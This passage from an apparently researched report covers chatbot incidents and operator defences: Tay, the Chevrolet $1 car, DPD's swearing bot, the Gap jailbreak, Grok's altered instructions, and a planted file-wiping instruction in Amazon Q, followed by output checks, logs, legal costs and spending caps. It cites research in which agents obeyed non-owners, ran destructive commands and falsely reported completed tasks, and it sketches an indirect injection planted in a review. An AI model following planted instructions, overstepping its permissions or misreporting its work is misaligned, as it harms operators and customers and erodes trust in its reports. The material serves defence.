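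Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that predates today's language models, posted on Twitter and learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft launched it in March 2016 and soon apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Some users made Tay post offensive text by telling it to repeat what they wrote, but it also produced other offensive tweets without such instructions. Tay published its own output, so users didn't need screenshots to embarrass Microsoft. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but didn't disclose the exact flaw. Microsoft suspended Tay and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, many of which may have been harmless.

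In the Chevrolet case, other people joined in after White's post. One got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1, and another got it to recommend a Tesla. Fullpath's defence shows how an operator can measure the wrong thing, because the chatbot did well against data theft but the pranksters weren't after data. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said it had thwarted every one of more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat and had never shared the dealer's data. In Horwitz's own post, however, Horwitz counted hundreds of attempts to hack the chat, all unsuccessful, and 3,000 attempts to get silly replies.

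In January 2024, a frustrated customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and criticise the company. IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* reports that the customer also asked for a poem about a useless chatbot, without mentioning DPD, and the model wrote about DPD's chatbot. DPD confirmed the exchange was genuine, blamed an error after a system update the day before, and disabled the AI part of the chatbot. Fortune (2024) reports that the AI part had been in use for years.

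In November 2025, Gap Inc. (2025) announced a digital assistant to help customers of its clothing brands with returns, payments and order tracking. Within about three weeks, someone got the chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, according to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*. Sierra, the startup that supplied the software, apologised to Gap.

Sierra said a "bad actor" had tried to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' agents. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its abuse detection stopped every attempt except those on Gap's agent, whose guardrails (the rules and filters that keep an agent on its subject) somebody had accidentally misconfigured. This is close to a natural experiment, because one person apparently tried similar methods on many agents from the same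 supplier, and only the misconfigured one failed. However, all the evidence comes from Sierra, which hasn't said how many attempts there were or how it checked the results.

Other companies' chatbots had the same problem as Sierra's. A reporter from The Information asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of 20, and it recommended two or three bottles. The chatbot of AutoRabit, which makes tools for software developers, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose. The reporter found both lapses in a day, even though neither company had attracted a determined attacker.

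### Planted messages and agents that publish

An attacker can also use an indirect prompt injection. Suppose Acme had an agent that read online reviews and posted public replies to them. An attacker could write a review containing an instruction to insult the next customer who complains. If the model followed it, the agent would post the insult from Acme's own account, so Acme couldn't dismiss it as a faked screenshot.

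*Agents of Chaos* reports an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with, and sometimes attacking, agents that could use tools and communicate with several people. The agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, failed to detect false identities and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In some cases they disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands.

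The experiment covered many kinds of failure and wasn't designed to measure embarrassment. Its eleven case studies can't show how often an attack would succeed. But an agent with an email account or a social media login would need only one of these weaknesses to send something damaging. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise, so an operator who wants to know what an agent has posted should check the account rather than ask the agent.

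Agents that contribute code carry a similar risk. A planted request in a public software project could lead a company's coding agent to propose a harmful or ridiculous change under the company's name. Other people might copy the change before the company withdrew it.

### Changing the instructions

Someone who can edit an agent's instructions doesn't need to persuade the model, and the change affects every conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions for several hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

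xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made the change and got round the company's review process. However, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, xAI didn't name the employee or disclose exactly how the instructions had changed.

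An insider did this, and the motive is unknown. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of answer after sending Grok a photograph from a dog show. She thought somebody had written the response into Grok's instructions and that a mistake made it appear much more often than intended. If so, the employee probably wanted readers to believe the claim and embarrassed xAI by accident. An outsider who gained the same access could embarrass the company on purpose.

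xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. A specialist interviewed for NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought that further changes to its instructions had encouraged this, and NPR reported no outside attacker. Reviewing instructions can stop a rogue employee, but reviewers can't reliably predict how a model will respond to a sentence they have approved.

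In July 2025, an intruder tampered with Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the software held a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the project, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version. The code contained an instruction for the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running.

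The intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). They also claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, to see if Amazon would publicly admit to poor security (PC Gamer, *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'*). Amazon's account of a syntax error fits either a deliberate defect or an ordinary mistake, and an intruder has an obvious reason to claim good intentions afterwards.

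If the stated motive is true, the intruder mainly wanted to embarrass Amazon, and succeeded without the agent producing any output. Amazon was embarrassed because it had sent the code to its customers. PC Gamer reports 927,289 installations for the extension as a whole but gives no figure for the affected version.

Amazon's slow disclosure made the story worse. According to CyberInsider, security researcher Michael Bargury traced the start of the attack to 13 July. Amazon published its notice on 23 July. A former manager at Amazon's cloud business told The Information that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

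### Pranksters, researchers and saboteurs

| Case | Who caused it | Known motive |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A group of users, according to Microsoft | Not established |
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | White, then many other users | Curiosity and amusement |
| DPD, 2024 | One customer | Frustration with the service |
| Grok, May 2025 | An insider, according to xAI | Not disclosed |
| Grok, July 2025 | No outside attacker reported | None |
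| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An intruder | Exposing poor security, according to the intruder |
| Gap, December 2025 | One "bad actor", according to Sierra | Not established |

None of these is a proven attempt to damage an operator's business. The person who tried more than a dozen of Sierra's clients may have been targeting Sierra, testing its product or enjoying the challenge. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023) found that some people only want to see what they can make a chatbot do, while others hope to profit.

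People can also profit from an embarrassing reply they had no part in causing. On 18 December 2025, Rezolve Ai (2025), which sells AI for customer service, issued a press release presenting the Gap incident as evidence that chatbots built on generic language models were failing in public.

Security researchers use many of the same methods as saboteurs but normally report what they find to the operator before publishing. An operator that treats them as enemies can create the embarrassment it wanted to avoid. Pen Test Partners, a British security company, found flaws in the train company Eurostar's chatbot during routine testing that Eurostar hadn't commissioned. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), the researchers said they were told that their actions could be seen as blackmail, and the article's headline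 focused on that accusation rather than the flaws.

### When the target is somebody else

An attacker who wants to embarrass an operator succeeds if the model's output appalls readers. Readers don't have to believe the output, as they would if the attacker's goal were to smear a politician, a competitor or a private person. A false accusation that nobody believes fails as a smear but can still make the operator look foolish.

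An agent that insults a third party can also harm its operator. In July 2025, Turkish media reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother. A court in Ankara then ordered restrictions on Grok, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

*AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, in which the ten leading chatbots gave false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. These figures don't separate errors that somebody may have encouraged from other errors, so they don't show how often anyone attempts a smear.

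### Does provoked output count?

Operators often object that a reply somebody worked hard to provoke reveals little about their service. Horwitz argues that real shoppers don't behave like the pranksters, and that human sales staff can also look silly in chats without making the news. A reader of The Autopian who claimed to have managed call centres for a decade replied that pranks are "absolutely normal behavior".

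The objection is strongest when the user supplied the words. Snapchat told Axios that the most common unacceptable responses from its chatbot were inappropriate words repeated in reply to users' questions. When a chatbot repeats a user's insult, that is little evidence of its operator's opinions, and the same applies to many of Tay's tweets.

The case for blaming the user is weaker when the model supplied the damaging part. DPD's customer asked for a poem about a chatbot, and the model added DPD's name and its failure to track parcels. The case is also weak when one plain question is enough, as with White's off-topic request, because an honest customer could ask it too.

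Meta made the same objection in April 2025, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's chatbots would have sexual conversations even with underage users. Meta called the newspaper's test "manufactured" but didn't deny the behaviour, and it changed the chatbots (Fortune, *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, 2025). The reporters had set up the conversations deliberately, but real teenagers could have had similar ones.

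A fair judgement therefore depends on how many attempts the user made, exactly what they wrote and whether a normal customer might get the same reply, but viral screenshots rarely include any of this information.

### Faked and trimmed screenshots

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat by editing the image, or by changing the web page's text in a browser before capturing it. Leaving something out is even easier. For example, a user can tell a chatbot to repeat a sentence and then crop out the instruction, which makes the screenshot misleading even though every word in it is genuine.

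Outsiders often can't check whether screenshots of a chatbot's embarrassing answers are real. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* describes tests about a day after the first posts. By then Fullpath had fixed the fault, and the chatbot refused every question unrelated to cars. The fix removed the easiest way to verify the screenshots, and the reporters couldn't prove they were real.

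The Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* describes a similar problem from 2024. Pictures from Google's Gemini showing Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers spread widely, but the news agency couldn't verify the prompts behind them. Google conceded that some of the tool's images were inaccurate or even offensive, so doubts about one screenshot don't prove that the system works properly.

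The uncertainty may tempt an operator to call a genuine screenshot fake. Chipotle's claim that a screenshot was "Photoshopped", for example, was hard to reconcile with what the company did to its chatbot. An operator should check its logs before denying anything, because a false denial would give the press a second story.

### Logs that can settle an argument

A useful log records the whole conversation, the version of the agent's instructions, the model's output, any action by a filter and the text the customer saw, since a filter may have replaced the model's reply. The log must also tie each conversation to the right customer. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* lists unverified chat IDs among the flaws in Eurostar's chatbot. If a server accepts any ID without checking it, the operator may be unable to show who wrote a message.

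Fullpath's logs gave it a partial defence. Business Insider confirmed from them that the chatbot had often refused silly requests and insisted on discussing cars. But the reporter saw only some of the logs, and they came from the company under criticism. Outside records are more convincing. For example, Bargury reconstructed the Amazon Q attack from GitHub Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that Amazon doesn't control.

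An operator can make its logs more credible by computing a digital fingerprint of each conversation and giving it to an outside organisation. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so the organisation could detect tampering without reading the customer's messages. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the original record was complete.

Keeping logs is risky because stored conversations contain personal details that a data thief might want. Acme could delete most conversations after a month or so and keep only those its filters had flagged, but it could not then verify a screenshot of an older chat that the filters had missed.

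### Keeping an agent to a narrow job

Safeguards can be built into the model or into the software around it. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* argues that all models are capable of bad behaviour and differ only in their guardrails. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) separates the two kinds of safeguard in an audit of leading chatbots, testing each model through the programming interface, where the company adds the fewest protections, and again through the public chat window. The difference between the results shows how much safety the full product adds. An operator could make the same comparison by sending identical questions to its agent with and without the operator's filters.

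As with freeloaders, instructions alone won't keep an agent on topic, so the host should also restrict what it can do. Acme could offer customers a menu for common tasks and call the model only to interpret details such as the make of a car. This would prevent customers from getting a poem from the agent, but also from asking an unusual question about their policy.

Limiting conversation length helps against attackers who gradually push a model into breaking its rules. Axios reports that Microsoft set such a limit for its Bing chatbot in 2023. A limit wouldn't have stopped White, who needed only one question.

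Configuration also needs testing. DPD blamed a system update, Sierra blamed misconfigured guardrails and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit. If those explanations are true, automatically sending a few dozen off-topic and provocative questions after every change might have exposed each problem within minutes. These tests would be cheap to run, but they can't cover every trick an attacker might try.

### Checking replies before customers see them

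An output check examines the agent's reply before the host displays it. The check can be a simple rule, a second language model or a small program trained to recognise unwanted text. If the reply fails, the host shows a standard message or asks the main model to try again.

Checking the reply is easier than checking the request in one respect: attackers can disguise a request in many ways, but an insult has to be recognisable to embarrass anyone. However, the host must hold back the text until the check is complete, so customers can't watch the answer appear word by word. Checking one sentence at a time reduces the delay but may miss a problem that is only apparent in the whole reply.

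A general safety filter would probably allow the agent to recommend a competitor, so the check would also need Acme's own list of prohibited content, including insults to the company, political opinions and promises the agent has no authority to make. Some of this can be checked without a language model. For example, the host could block invented prices by rejecting any premium that didn't come from the quote tool. But if a customer types "sell me a policy for $1" and the model replies "Agreed", the reply contains no number to check, so the check must cover the customer's message too.

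The direct cost is small. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the second model, at the prices given earlier, each check costs about 0.014 cents if the model reads 650 tokens of rules and conversation and returns a five-token verdict without reasoning tokens. Acme's insurance quote costs roughly four cents. Wrongly blocked replies are a bigger problem, because a check that rejected 1% of good replies would disrupt 100 of Acme's 10,000 daily exchanges.

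No check catches every embarrassing reply. One that caught 90% would have let through about three of the 30 in the Chevrolet case, and one of those could still have gone viral. Fullpath also began automatically banning people who abused its chatbot. Bans limit further attempts, but they don't stop an attacker from posting a screenshot they already have.

### Review before publication

Human review is most practical where an agent publishes only a few items a day, such as company announcements or proposed changes to software. A reviewer can catch problems of tone and context that a list of forbidden subjects would often miss. Review is impractical for a service like Grok, which answers a stream of public questions, because people expect a reply straight away. Such a service could still hold back posts on sensitive subjects, or delay them briefly so that staff could stop them.

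Reviewers also need to see changes to the agent, not only its posts. An output check wouldn't have stopped the Amazon Q intruder, because the problem was in the software Amazon released. Requiring a second person to approve every change before release might have stopped the intruder, if nobody could use a stolen token to skip the approval. Applying the same rule to an agent's instructions would make it harder for one employee to do what xAI described, but it would also slow an urgent correction when an agent is already producing offensive replies.

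## What embarrassing output costs the operator

Whether human review is worth the delay depends on how much an embarrassing reply would cost, which an operator usually can't find out because reputational damage doesn't appear on a bill. Wasted or stolen compute is much easier to measure because the operator is billed for it. Ten thousand pointless questions would add about $408 to Acme's invoice, and victims of stolen keys have counted losses of up to $1 million from their bills.

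After an agent produces embarrassing output, people may trust the company less, customers may leave, the operator may take the agent offline, someone may sue, or a regulator may step in. None of the studies and cases cited here isolates the harm caused by an attacker.

### How people judge a company after its software fails

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021, *Journal of Marketing*) tested in eight experiments whether people judge a company less harshly when an algorithm makes a mistake than when an employee does. In a preliminary study, 403 adults on the crowdwork site MTurk read about a fictional investment company. Half read that it used either algorithms or employees to reduce its clients' risks. The other half read that an algorithm or a manager had made an error that lost customers money. Everyone then rated the company on five scales, such as bad to good. The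 table gives the average ratings, where higher is better.

| | Algorithm | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 5.55 | 5.31 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) |
| After an error | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.92 |
| Drop | 1.00 | 1.68 | |

The difference after an error is about 0.55 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The paper also reports that errors had no significant overall effect on ratings. That can't be right with 403 participants and averages this far apart, and the cause is probably a wrong setting in the statistics software.

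Two further experiments measured what people did. In one, 157 Americans read that a fictional electronics retailer had run a charity advertisement referring to Covid-19 as the "Chinese Virus" and then apologised. They could donate part of their $1.50 fee through the retailer. They gave 20.7 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 7.8 cents if managers had, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

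In the other experiment, 233 people read that an advice website had given poor young couples bad financial advice. They then wrote career tips for the site, averaging 3.19 tips if an algorithm was to blame and 2.49 if an employee was. This result is less reliable because Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi give an overall average of 2.52, which is impossible if the two groups were similar in size. Neither experiment included people who hadn't read about an error, so the results compare blaming an algorithm with blaming an employee but don't measure how much harm the error itself did.

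Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi attribute the difference to people seeing an algorithm as less able to form intentions than a person. People therefore hold the algorithm less responsible and judge the company less harshly. But in their experiments, people were less forgiving when the algorithm had human characteristics, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A support chatbot uses machine learning, interacts with customers and often has a human name, so its operator can't count on being forgiven.

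In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises companies that give a program a name and a personality to watch it more closely and plan for damage control. Leaving out the name has a drawback, though, because earlier research that Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi review found that people like human-like products more while they work properly. Srinivasan also advises companies that use technology to supervise an algorithm to publicise this, but says it may be wiser to keep quiet about human supervisors. On that advice, Acme should mention its output filter after an incident.

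It's hard to say how the results would change if an attacker were involved. People might blame the attacker, who clearly intended the harm. But Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi cite research showing that customers get angry when they think a company could have prevented the harm, and the guardrail misconfiguration in the Gap incident was preventable. The three experiments also measured reactions right after people read a short description of a fictional company, so they are weak evidence of whether a real customer would renew a policy six months later.

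### Lost customers and a lost service

Lost sales are easier to define than lost trust, but an operator may be unable to detect them. Suppose 5% of Acme's 10,000 daily exchanges lead to the sale of a policy, or 15,000 sales in a 30-day month. If an embarrassing reply puts off one buyer in a hundred, Acme sells 150 fewer policies and, at a profit of $100 each, loses $15,000. Chance alone would typically make two ordinary months differ by about 150 sales, and advertising and the time of year would add to the variation, so Acme would be unable to prove the loss.

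If the story had spread in only one region, Acme could estimate its effect by comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. When a story spreads across the whole country, there is no unaffected region to use for comparison.

Output that causes public outrage doesn't always drive users away, and can even attract them. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Grok's user base grew enormously in December 2025, when the chatbot was producing the sexualised images that later led to investigations. An insurer is unlikely to benefit in this way.

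An operator can calculate part of the cost of taking its agent offline. If 1,000 of Acme's customers telephoned each day instead, and each call took $5 of staff time, Acme would spend $5,000 a day on calls and save $408 in model charges. DPD and Microsoft both responded to embarrassing output by switching off the AI. An attacker who wants to stop an agent from working could therefore try to embarrass its operator instead of flooding the agent with requests.

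### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

A court or tribunal can put an exact price on some of the harm. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied, and did not get the reduction.

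The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

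Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and Moffatt had asked an honest question. To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance had caused a loss.

Someone who deliberately manipulated a chatbot would probably fail on the fourth point. The person who got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1 could hardly claim to have believed the offer. The fifth point would also be difficult, because damages put claimants in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and someone who hasn't paid anything usually has no loss to recover. But Rivers decided a negligence claim, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a chatbot's promise can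 form a binding contract.

The result could be different if the attacker and the customer were different people. Suppose an attacker plants text that makes an airline's agent promise refunds to everyone who asks. A customer who knows nothing about this would be relying on the promise as reasonably as Moffatt did. The argument would be about negligence, and the operator would have to defend its precautions. Prompt injection is so well known that an operator with no protection against it would have a weak defence.

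Other courts may not follow the decision closely. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes it as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a legal mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so a better-prepared operator might succeed with that defence.

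### Regulators and Grok's images

The largest official response so far followed the sexualised images that Grok produced in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that one group of researchers estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

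Most of these users seem to have wanted the pictures rather than to embarrass Grok's operator, so the case is evidence of how authorities react to an agent's public output, but not of what an attacker can achieve.

Ofcom, the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation was still open on 14 October, with no finding against X. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make internet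 providers block a site.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns a different company. On 3 December 2026 the Commission still hadn't reached a decision on X. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect the same week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones.

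Oregon and Virginia sued defendants including X and SpaceX, which now owns both X and Grok's developer, formerly xAI, on 23 November 2026. According to The Record, the states allege that executives deliberately allowed the images in order to win users. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) also accuses the companies of promoting their products as safe. An operator would be in a much stronger position if it had advertised its agent honestly and maintained reasonable safeguards that an attacker got past once.

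Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described some of the consequences to prospective investors in its *S-1/A*. The document lists investigations, class-action lawsuits and a privacy inquiry that Ireland's data protection regulator opened in February 2026. SpaceX also says it has lost access to certain markets in the past, but doesn't say there whether Grok's images were the reason. Companies list many possible harms in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't estimates of what will happen.

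Most operators face less regulation than X. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Acme's quote agent would probably be exempt. An agent that posts on a social network might not be, since the Act treats AI-generated content that users share there like content a person made.

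### What a share price can show

In August 2026, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for legal losses it considered probable, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) explains that the company's legal disputes also concern privacy and patents, so the sum is not the cost of Grok's images alone. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links an earlier figure of more than $500 million to the images alone, but that figure may also cover other disputes.

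SpaceX's shares fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading on the day of the August disclosure. Someone looking for the price of a scandal could put the two facts together. But SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a listed company that same day, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) attributes the fall to $18 billion of capital spending. The starting point matters too. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that the shares had risen 9.4% during the day's normal trading. A rise of 9.4% followed by a fall of 8% leaves the price about 0.6% higher than it began:

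1.094 × 0.92 = 1.006

Economists use an event study to try to isolate one event's effect on a share price. They estimate how much the price would normally have moved that day, given the whole market's movement, and subtract this from the actual change. The remainder still includes the effect of any other news about the company.

Suppose this remainder is typically 3% up or down on an ordinary day. A single incident that cost a company 1% of its value would then be impossible to pick out. Averaging over 100 unrelated incidents at different companies would reduce the typical random variation to 0.3%, and an average loss of 1% would stand out. The researchers would have to exclude days with other major news, such as SpaceX's results. To measure the harm done by attackers, they would also have to compare provoked incidents with similar unprovoked ones, and companies don't always disclose which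 kind they suffered.

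## Spending caps and step limits, and what they cost

An operator can cap what its agent spends on model calls, but not the harm from an embarrassing reply. The host can check the running total before each call and block the call if the total has reached the cap, and the provider can do the same for the whole account. These caps also stop legitimate work, so an attacker who can use up the budget can put the agent out of service.

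### Four limits before each call

Zhang and colleagues, who measured how padded tool replies raise an agent's bill, also designed four limits for the host. The host applies them before passing a tool's reply to the model, because the operator pays for the reply only when the model processes it. The table shows the middle of their three settings.

| Limit | The host stops when | Main target |
|---|---|---|
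| Context size | A call exceeds 20,000 input tokens, or the session exceeds 50,000 | Contexts that are already long |
| Growth | A call has over 10,000 more input tokens than the last one, or over 2,000 more if that is also over three times the first call | Sudden padding |
| Steps | The agent exceeds five tool rounds in a row, three tool calls in a round or 15 in total | Loops |
| Spending | The session has cost more than $0.10 | Long outputs, and anything the other limits miss |

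A tool that returned 100,000 tokens would exceed the growth limit immediately, and the operator would never pay for the reply. The earlier example of a 20-call task starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 with each reply, so it would never exceed the growth limit. But the step limit would stop it after five rounds of tool use, whether or not anyone was attacking.

### Alerts, caps and late bills

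OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both alerts and hard limits. An alert notifies somebody that spending has reached a certain level, but the agent keeps working. Once spending reaches a hard limit, the agent's requests fail until the next month or until somebody raises the limit. If an alert arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., an attack costing $16 a minute will have cost another $4,800.

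A spending limit shown on a settings page may not stop spending. In May 2024, Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed a new monthly cap for projects because it removed the risk of "accidental bankruptcy" from a public demonstration. In a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, customers were dismayed to learn that a project's budget no longer capped spending. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that hard limits were added on 22 July 2026, but the operator has to turn them on.

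Alerts and caps depend on the provider's running total, which can lag behind actual use. Google's *Billing* gives a delay of up to about ten minutes for its Gemini models and warns that agent sessions may run past a project's cap. The customer pays for the excess, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. A ten-minute delay would cost $160 at $16 a minute, or almost $21,000 at $125,000 an hour, the rate in the largest theft that Google has described.

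PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted every key. The system was probably still counting earlier use. Google's cost charts can take 24 hours to update, so watching the account more closely doesn't solve this.

A host that adds up the token counts from each reply avoids the delay, but it can't count calls that a thief makes directly with a stolen key. The operator therefore needs one limit in the host and another at the provider. Intruders with privileged accounts can remove billing limits, so Unit 42 also advises companies to review who has permission to change them.

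### What providers offered in late 2026

The three largest providers each set an automatic monthly spending limit that rises with the customer's tier, and let the operator set a lower one. Google's figures date from August 2026.

| Provider | Automatic ceiling on paid tiers | Optional lower cap | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 | Organisation or workspace | No ceiling for customers on custom terms, and no separate cap on the default workspace |
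| OpenAI | $500, $5,000 or $200,000 | Organisation, project or key | The operator must turn the cap on, and spending can slightly exceed it |
| Google (Gemini API) | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to $100,000 and above | Project | A delay of about ten minutes, and no caps for accounts that pay by invoice |

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* describes an option to cap a single key. Mistral lets operators cap each workspace and rejects requests above the cap, according to its *Usage limits*.

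New users of Google's Gemini API normally pay in advance, and Google lets them set a monthly limit on automatic top-ups.

The automatic ceilings protect small customers much better than growing ones. Acme's 10,000 exchanges a day cost about $12,240 in a 30-day month, so it would need Anthropic's highest standard tier. That tier's ceiling is $200,000, over 16 times Acme's normal bill. Its quota is also larger, and a thief who used all of it on Opus 5.5 would spend $80 a minute and reach the ceiling in under 42 hours.

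OpenAI raises a customer's spending limit to $200,000 once the customer has bought $500 of credit in total. If an account buys credit automatically, a thief's use could qualify the account for the higher limit. Customers with no spending limit are likely to be large companies, whose quotas let a thief spend fastest.

### How a cap becomes an outage

Suppose Acme caps its monthly spending at $15,000. By the end of the fifteenth day, it has spent $6,120 on ordinary work and has $8,880 left. A thief spending $80 a minute uses that up in 111 minutes, and the agent stops. If the agent stayed off for the remaining 15 days, handling customers by telephone would cost $75,000 at the earlier estimate of $5,000 a day, more than eight times what the thief took. Acme could cancel the stolen key and raise the cap much sooner, but only if someone authorized to do so is available.

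A cap can cause an outage without an attacker. In *[Bug/Support] Tier 3-eligible billing account stuck on Tier 1* (2026), a Google customer reported that Google had wrongly moved the company to its lowest paid tier. The company reached the $250 ceiling on 17 July, and Google paused every project on the account, including those in public use.

A quota refills within minutes, whereas a monthly cap can keep an agent offline for weeks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists a separate error code for each kind of limit and warns that retrying won't restore access once a billing limit is reached. Acme could program its host to retry after a quota error but alert staff when the agent reaches a cap.

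The problem also arises with a small budget. In the sessions that Zhang and colleagues priced, ordinary ones cost $0.014 on average and attacked ones cost $0.82. So $100 covers:

$100 ÷ $0.014 ≈ 7,100 ordinary sessions

$100 ÷ $0.82 ≈ 120 attacked sessions

If a fraction x of sessions are attacked, the average session costs (1 − x) × $0.014 + x × $0.82. The table shows roughly how many honest sessions the agent completes before the $100 runs out.

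| Share of sessions attacked | Honest sessions completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7,143 |
| 1% | 4,488 |
| 5% | 1,750 |
| 10% | 951 |

An attacker who reaches one session in a hundred therefore takes away more than a third of the service. Without the cap, every honest user would get an answer, but the operator would also pay for all the attacked sessions.

A shorter budget period shortens the outage. If Acme set a limit of $500 a day in its host, it would have some room above its usual $408, and service would resume the next morning. But an attacker could use up the budget again every day, and $500 might not be enough for an unusually busy day.

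### Separate budgets for tasks and users

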